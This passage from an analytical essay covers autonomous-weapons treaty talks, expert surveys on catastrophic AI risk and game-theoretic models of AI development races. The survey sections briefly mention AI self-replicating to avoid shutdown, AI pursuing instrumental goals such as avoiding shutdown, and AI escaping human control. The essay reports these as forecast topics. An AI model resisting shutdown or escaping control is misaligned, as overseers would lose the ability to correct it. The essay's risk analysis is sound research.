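The American government was equally unwilling to accept binding limits from other states. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a treaty. The Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

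The convention works by consensus, so one government can block what the other 127 want. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's reporting, says the United States preferred voluntary norms and would largely leave controls to each state. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that Washington had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

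Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the last night. Supporters of a treaty first proposed a binding protocol, then a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. This account comes from a supporter of a treaty and describes a closed meeting, but JURIST also names Russia and the United States among the powers that prevented a negotiating mandate.

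The conference gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028, starting in 2027, to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts now have something to draft, which supports Thöni's view, but any government that rejected binding rules in 2026 can reject them again in 2028.

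Washington took much the same position in Geneva as it had with Anthropic. Parnell had said that the Pentagon did not want weapons without human involvement, yet the administration would not accept that limit in a contract and opposed negotiating a binding version with other states. It may be sincere about its present intentions but want the freedom to change them if an enemy fields such weapons first. Britain was also cautious and did not back a call by 50 states in October for a strict negotiating mandate, but nine days after the conference ended, Burnham asked the world to keep humans in control of AI.

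The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). If the Pentagon meets that date, the command will have started work more than a year before the Geneva experts' mandate ends. It will give the United States more forces and plans that a strict treaty might disrupt, though it need not remove people from decisions to fire.

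### Human control of nuclear weapons

Rival powers have agreed more easily about nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and included no way to verify compliance. It also covered only the decision to launch, so either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. If a president acted on a false warning from an AI system, a human would still have made the decision.

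The closest thing to a reaffirmation is the agreement that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting, to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. This covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker commitment, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is "involved" without having much control. It also applies only to major decisions, which might not include an attack by a single drone.

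These cases only partly support the idea that rivals agree more readily on narrow prohibitions than on general restraint. A ban on autonomous weapons is narrower than a slowdown of all AI development, but it still failed to get a negotiating mandate. The same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army depended on them, whereas several armies already see autonomous weapons as an advantage. The nuclear statement succeeded mainly because neither leader wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

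The experts who begin drafting in 2027 may therefore make the most progress on weapons that no commander would want. In a 2022 working paper, China called an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expect. A ban on weapons with all five features would rule out few systems that anyone is likely to build. A ban on any weapon that cannot be stopped would be more useful, and commanders have their own reasons to want to be able to stop their weapons.

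## Why do informed people disagree about the danger?

Deciding whether to release a powerful model is harder than agreeing that people should be able to stop a weapon, because the release decision depends on how likely a disaster is and how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose four developers each have a model that might cause a catastrophe, and each will release its model only if the risk is below the developer's limit.

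| Developer | Estimated risk | Highest risk it accepts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | Releases |
| B | 20% | 5% | Stops |
| C | 5% | 10% | Releases |
| D | 5% | 1% | Stops |

A and B disagree about how large the risk is. If tests convinced both that it was 2 per cent, both would release. C and D already agree on the size of the risk, and they would still disagree about whether to release if they both revised their estimate to 2 per cent. They would make the same decision only if evidence moved the estimate below 1 per cent or above 10 per cent, and even then they would apply different standards to the next model.

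Interests can cause the same split. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion but has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the company would go bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, far more than the release would earn, but the company's own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. Its directors may accept the 5 per cent estimate, and even agree that nobody should impose such losses on others, and still be tempted to go ahead. They also have a reason to say publicly that the risk is 1 per cent, or to convince themselves that it is. The company would then look the same as developer A to an outsider.

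### When should talking produce agreement?

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people's estimates of how likely something is must be equal if they start with the same beliefs, update them correctly on whatever evidence they see, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. They do not have to show each other their evidence.

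For example, two evaluators both start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. The first runs a test and gets a result that is four times as likely if the model is dangerous, so she raises her estimate to 31 per cent. The second runs an unrelated test and gets a result that is half as likely if the model is dangerous, so he lowers his to 5 per cent. When they exchange estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, and both arrive at 18 per cent.

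Aumann's proof considers all the situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. The first person's estimate must be the same in all of them, or it would not be common knowledge, so it equals her average over the whole set. The same is true of the second person. Because they started with the same beliefs, their averages over that set must match, and so must their estimates.

Competing companies and governments meet almost none of these conditions. They do not start with the same beliefs, and logic does not require them to. They keep many of their test results and internal forecasts secret. Most importantly, they have reasons to mislead each other. The second evaluator moved to 18 per cent because he trusted that his colleague's 31 per cent reflected something she had seen. A developer that suspects a rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down has no reason to revise its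 estimate. People within an organisation also have different estimates, and its public position may match none of them.

Outside inspectors could fix part of this by making a company's test results credible to its rivals, but they could not give everyone the same starting beliefs. Aumann's theorem also does not apply to values, so C and D could satisfy all of its conditions and still disagree about them.

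### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment in which 22 people with opposing views spent eight weeks trying to resolve their dispute but narrowed it very little. It took place in April and May 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI.

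The participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work | 90% | 88% |
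| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many of those who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

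The two groups mostly agreed that very capable AI was coming, and gave fairly similar odds that it would eventually go badly. They disagreed much more about when that would happen. Someone who expects people to remain in charge until 2450 has little reason to slow development in 2026, even if they take the long-run danger seriously. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

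They found few questions that could settle the matter soon. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap, though an unlikely and alarming answer could move people much further. The sceptics said they distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of danger. Sam Altman's change of mind after the Hugging Face incident followed that pattern.

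The two groups' disagreements on specific questions stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of how the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species extinct. Both starting points are defensible, and it is hard to imagine an experiment before 2030 that would show which one suits AI.

One reader of the institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people worried about the danger need complicated arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade good forecasters was a bad sign. This reply would be stronger if skill at short-range forecasting clearly extended to forecasts about 2100. The institute's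 *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats that as an open question, to be revisited as forecasts for 2030 can be checked.

### What researchers and forecasters expect now

Later surveys reached many more people. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasoning and revise their answers.

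Two surveys date from 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, collected shortly before the Hugging Face incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports answers from people who work on American national security, collected between the end of April and mid-July.

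| Survey | What counts as a catastrophe | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, from dangerous AI capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years because of AI, by 2100 | Median expert 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
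| Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | AI causes at least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance |

The figures differ partly because the surveys covered different outcomes. A cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, so one person could consistently give a 20 per cent chance of such an attack and a 1 per cent chance of losing a tenth of humanity. Experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for smaller disasters. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The public's figure was much lower, at 35 per cent.

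Survey results also depend on how a question is worded and who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, answering a question adapted from the 2023 survey, gave a median of about 50 per cent before the event began, ten times the researchers' figure. People who are already worried are more likely to attend such an event. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that some questions in the researchers' survey told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task.

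People who rarely think about extinction will still estimate its probability when a survey asks them to. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most of them were not preoccupied with extinction. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5 per cent, since a person can think a disaster is possible but worry mostly about other things.

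Real disagreement remains after these allowances. The mean in the 2023 survey was three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Many respondents were also unsure themselves. Grace and colleagues report that 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all the panel's questions, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for about as much of the variation in forecasts as disagreement between experts.

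Ignorance may explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports on a survey of 111 AI experts. Only 21 per cent of them had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and the superforecasters of 2023 studied it for 80 hours without becoming much more concerned.

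Estimates of the danger also depend on how forecasters expect other people to react. On the 2026 panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some nevertheless doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. Such low estimates depend partly on governments taking safety seriously in time, so they would no longer be justified if officials cited them as a reason to do nothing.

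Opinion on the speed of AI development may be shifting. In a 2023 survey, researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the size of any change is uncertain.

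### How much risk is too much?

Even people who accepted the same estimate would need a standard to judge it by. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts in Saeri's study put 18 of their 24 risks at or above that level if nobody took extra precautions, and five above it even with practical precautions.

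Some people building frontier AI have given estimates just as high. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had each mentioned a probability of roughly 10 to 25 per cent for an AI catastrophe, and that all three kept building AI. They may tolerate more risk than most people. They may also believe the risk would be as high without them, but that is a claim about their rivals and could be wrong.

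AI's benefits make the choice harder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Rapid progress would therefore save 1.15 million lives that year. The panel's forecasts also imply that rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people at today's population, so the added risk equals about 64 million expected deaths. Saving that many lives at the 2050 rate would take about 56 years.

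This rough arithmetic combines medians from separate questions and leaves out every other benefit and harm. But the totals are close enough that two people could accept all the numbers and choose differently. One might give more weight to patients who will certainly die without better medicine, while the other might want to go slowly because a catastrophe would also prevent future generations from being born.

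### Fifty practices that most experts supported

Experts who disagree about the danger can still agree on precautions. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about what leading developers should do to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Fifty-one replied, and on average they agreed with every statement. Ninety-eight per cent agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess a model's risks before releasing it, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, restrict how people use it, and have testers attack it to find its weaknesses.

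A and B disagree about the risk, which one puts at 1 per cent and the other at 20, but both can want a test that might show who is right. A test also costs much less than cancelling a model.

The statements were also easy to agree with because they didn't require respondents to make trade-offs. A respondent could support testing for dangerous capabilities without deciding which result should stop a release or how many months the tests should take. Developers A, B, C and D could all have strongly agreed and still made different decisions. The sample was small, and Schuett's team chose whom to invite. The team had in mind companies like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the results provide little evidence about Chinese developers. Respondents also could not commit their employers to anything.

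*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a later survey by Risto Uuk and colleagues, asked a different group of 76 experts the harder question of which of 27 measures would work. The group included specialists in infrastructure, democracy and discrimination. Incident reporting, outside audits before release and risk assessments before release each had more than 60 per cent agreement for all four kinds of risk studied. So support for these basic practices extends beyond AI safety specialists, though it is well short of 98 per cent.

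Researchers in the 2023 survey were divided about the speed of progress, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority.

### Do money and national interest shape beliefs?

Employees of AI companies agreed with Schuett's 50 statements more, on average, than the academics and campaigners did, although AI companies would have to carry out the practices described. If money determined people's opinions, the employees should have been the least enthusiastic. Perhaps the companies had already adopted many of the practices, or the invited employees were those who cared most about safety.

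Some evidence, however, is consistent with self-interest influencing people's views. According to Tech Brew (2025), a University College London survey found that 25 per cent of respondents who worked in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20 per cent of the British public. Academics who study AI were closer to the public, and were even more likely than the public to want companies to ask the original creators for permission. The difference between industry and the public is small, though, and concerns copyright rather than catastrophic risk.

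Executives' forecasts are harder to interpret. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent. The leaders had a motive to exaggerate, because the promise of superintelligence attracts investors, but they had also seen models that nobody outside their companies could use. Either fact could explain the gap between their forecasts and the panel's.

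National interest seems to affect what officials pay attention to as much as what they believe. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 72 per cent of respondents put misuse by adversaries among the three greatest AI threats to American security, as one would expect from people whose job is to watch adversaries. A third also expected AI to escape human control irrecoverably within ten years, so their job had not kept them from seeing other dangers. The US Treasury argued against a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That is a claim about what a pause would achieve, and someone could make it whether they thought the danger tiny or enormous.

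People who warn about AI have interests too. The forum reader who distrusted long arguments pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by admitting a mistake. Critics of the leading companies allege a commercial motive, calling safety talk a bid for regulatory capture.

But some people give warnings that go against their own interests. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, an Anthropic safety researcher publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a report that Marcus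 Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. A company looking for customers would be unlikely to choose these messages. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

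When people sacrifice something to give a warning, that is good evidence that they mean it, which removes one obstacle to the kind of agreement Aumann described. It is weaker evidence that they are right, since many of Coxon's colleagues had seen much the same things and stayed. Their staying is also hard to interpret, because a developer tends to lose employees who find its risks unacceptable and to hire people who accept them. Over time, opinion inside the company can shift towards continuing, even if nobody lies or changes their mind.

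## Does competition undo shared concern?

Even if every developer's directors were as worried as its most worried employees, they might still build dangerous systems, because each has to guess what its rivals will do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how this race to the bottom happens. One company spends less on safety so that it can work faster. Its rivals start to fall behind, so they spend less too. The companies end up in much the same positions as before but with riskier products, though all of them would have preferred to stay careful.

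Competition doesn't cause a race to the bottom on safety in every industry. Drug companies also profit from being first to market, but Askell and colleagues think that regulators, courts and customers have made it too costly for them to neglect safety. AI customers apply less pressure, because they can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. A race to the bottom also requires a real advantage to being first, and a company that comes second can sometimes do better by learning from the leader's research.

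### Two games

Whether shared concern is enough depends on what each company would gain by cutting safety while the others stayed careful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates two possibilities with simple payoffs. In the tables below, the first number in each pair is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. Higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, cutting safety pays whatever the other side does:

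| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. A promise to be careful does not help, since each would gain by breaking it.

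In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to be careful if the other is:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, if B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful too and 3 by racing ahead. But if B races, A does better by racing too. The companies could end up both being careful or both racing, depending on what they expect of each other. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will be. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would be careful.

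If the AI race is an assurance game, companies that want safety mainly need good evidence that their rivals want it too. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for example by fining companies that race.

### How much caution a lead allows

Developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between several teams to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets a payoff of zero.

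A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to a losing team, where *e* is the losing team's enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival winning. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. The leader's choice of safety, *s*, follows in four steps:

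1. To overtake, the second team has to make up the distance *d* by taking fewer precautions, so its safety must be just below *s* − *d*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *d* to it.
2. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*.
3. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* − *d* is more than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* being more than *d*/*e*.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more.

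This matches the result that Armstrong and his co-authors give. For a leader who is ahead by 0.2, it means:

| Enmity | Safety the leader chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The teams in all three rows know the same facts and think a disaster equally bad. The risk in the last row is four times that in the first only because the teams mind losing to each other more. If their enmity were 0.2 or less, the leader could justify complete safety.

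The lead is measured as a fraction of the extra time that complete safety would take. If that is a year, a lead of 0.2 is about ten weeks, roughly the gap between some of the leading American companies. Enmity probably varies more. An executive who would be disappointed to lose to another American company may regard a Chinese victory as a disaster. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Someone with that view can justify much less caution when the nearest rival is Chinese than when it is American.

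Hostility also affects whether a country that is behind will take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states, concludes that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the country behind is not very capable, that country does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

The percentages in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and every precaution slows a company down. Real precautions sometimes make a product better, since customers do not want an agent that deletes their files. But the model shows that companies can agree completely about the danger and still take large risks.

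### More rivals and more information

Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's capabilities.

For example, suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution, and suppose enmity is 1. Their formulas then give these average risks of disaster:

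| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that cannot tell whether it is in a close race chooses its precautions for an average one. But a leader that discovers a rival just behind it has a reason to cut its precautions immediately.

Both results have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a later model in which the effect of information is less one-sided. States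 that learn about each other may compete less if they find they are far apart in capability, or harder if they find they are close.

A company may rush if it learns that a rival's capabilities have nearly caught up with its own, but it has less reason to if it learns that the rival is testing carefully. Evaluators embedded at a developer could in principle confirm that it is keeping its safety promises without revealing how capable its next model is. Public leaderboards, by contrast, mostly rank models by capability.

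### When companies copy the winner

The teams in Armstrong's model calculate their best move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume instead that developers tend to imitate whoever is doing well. They simulated a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and race through a series of steps towards a large prize. Careful developers pay for safety at every step. Careless ones work faster but risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned.

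The length of the race makes a big difference. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything a developer earns along the way. If everyone is careless, and carelessness makes developers one and a half times as fast, they reach the prize sooner but may lose it. When the risk of disaster is above 33 per cent, the group therefore does better if everyone is careful. But a careless developer competing with a careful one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it. Because of this temptation, careful behaviour spreads by imitation only when the risk is above 78 per cent.

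Between 33 and 78 per cent, the developers would all be better off if they were careful, but they become careless anyway. Han and his co-authors call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful there. Above this range, developers are careful without being told to be. Some of the simulated developers began carefully and then copied their opponent's previous move. This strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but in short races it did not change the overall result.

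In a long race, steady income matters more than the distant prize, and careful developers usually take over. Han and colleagues think the danger then is that companies will be too cautious. They also think regulation would do harm in a short race if the risk were below 33 per cent, because it would delay AI's benefits to society. That conclusion depends on their measure of welfare, which averages the competitors' payoffs and leaves out bystanders. A 30 per cent risk may be worth taking for the sake of speed if all that could be lost is a product, but not if it could kill people who had no part in the race.

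In the original simulation, any developer could meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, reran it on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Careless behaviour became much less common, and they suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected companies. This may work better for the wider AI industry, where small firms watch a few leaders, than for the leaders, who nearly all compete with one another.

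### A catastrophe that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger might not make everyone stop if the catastrophe would hit everyone regardless of who caused it.

Suppose two rivals are close to artificial general intelligence. A successful system is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both sides equally. Tan's equations give these expected payoffs:

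| | Catastrophe costs each side 1,000 | Catastrophe costs each side 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −130 | −330 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −200 | −400 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 70 | 70 |

In both columns, a company that deploys first expects a large loss, but it still does better by 70 than if it lets its rival deploy first. Doubling the damage doesn't change that difference, because the company suffers the damage either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which a company deploys despite expecting a loss. In the first column, the region includes any prize worth between 12.5 and 262.5. In the second, the upper limit is 512.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

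A company has even more reason to race if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it believes that its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the company's advantage from going first rises from 70 to 170, and if a catastrophe costs 2,000, it rises to 270. So the worse the company thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan thinks this describes real developers, and notes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all defended building powerful AI by pointing to what less responsible people would do with it, though they cannot all be the most responsible.

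Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not stop the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. Events since the Hugging Face break-in only partly fit this prediction. The leading companies are still competing to build more capable models, but OpenAI paused some of its training.

The main weakness of the argument is that the table has no row in which both sides wait. If both waited and got zero, neither would want to go first and expect to lose 130. Each would deploy only if it thought the other was about to, which makes this an assurance game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that cooperation can be stable when the risk from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan says his result differs because the report models the decision to start racing,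 while he models a race already under way, in which each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted.

The risk of a shared catastrophe can deter a company from racing only if the company still believes its rivals might wait. Describing the race as unstoppable may weaken that belief and so make the race harder to stop.

### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a bond that a developer would pay before deployment and forfeit if it released a system without independent safety certification. In theory, the bond would have to be twice what a catastrophe would cost each side, and Tan admits nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were global ruin. A smaller bond would still discourage some reckless releases.

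The second remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers in the first column, guaranteeing the loser about 49 per cent of the prize would remove the reason to deploy too early. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reached a similar conclusion by adding a pledge to Armstrong's model. Each company promises to give part of any enormous profits to good causes if it wins. The losers then mind losing less, so the leader can be more careful. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.2, and the companies promise to give away half. If they care about the good causes as much as about winning, their enmity falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The risk falls by less if they care less about the causes.

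Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by signing the pledge, and would gain most when the race was most dangerous. Making the winner pay would be difficult, because a company with AI powerful enough to earn such profits might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to enforce its promise. The pledge also suits companies better than governments. A government that fears military domination by its rival would get little comfort from a share of the profits.

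### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that supporters of racing have the payoffs wrong. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma shown earlier and change three of its numbers, which turns it into the assurance game:

1. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. A race leaves less time for safety research at every stage, because each generation of models is replaced sooner. It also raises dangers that technical research alone cannot remove, such as a preventive war by the side that expects to lose.
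2. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not end up dominating anyone. A rival could steal the model's weights, sabotage the data centre or simply catch up.
3. They raise the payoff when both sides are careful from 3 to 5, because rivals who cooperate can also share safety techniques and reduce the risk of war.

The first two changes are not enough, because with only those, a company with a careful rival gets a payoff of 3 whether it races or not. The argument therefore depends on the third change, which is justified only if rivals could cooperate and would benefit as much as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope. They warn readers to rely on the order of the payoffs and not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

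The exact numbers do affect how much trust is needed. In the final table, being careful while the other side races is worth 0. If a government thinks that outcome would be a disaster and values it at −10, it should be careful only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that its rival will be too, up from just over 33 per cent. An official who fears Chinese domination could therefore accept that the race is an assurance game and still want to race.

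Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country's behaviour affects what its rivals do. If the United States races, China has more reason to believe that restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they did not think a race to artificial general intelligence had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between companies and countries. In late 2026, that view is harder to defend for the American companies, several of whose leaders say they are moving too fast, than for the Chinese government, whose stated priority is to spread AI through the economy.

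Others have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race assume, the race could provoke a war between great powers. They also expect the race to increase the danger of losing control of AI and to undermine liberal democracy. Like others, they describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a series of games about the race to include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

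These arguments show that cooperation could last if it began. It may not begin, though, because racing is also stable in an assurance game when each side expects the other to race.

### Have the leaders really tried?

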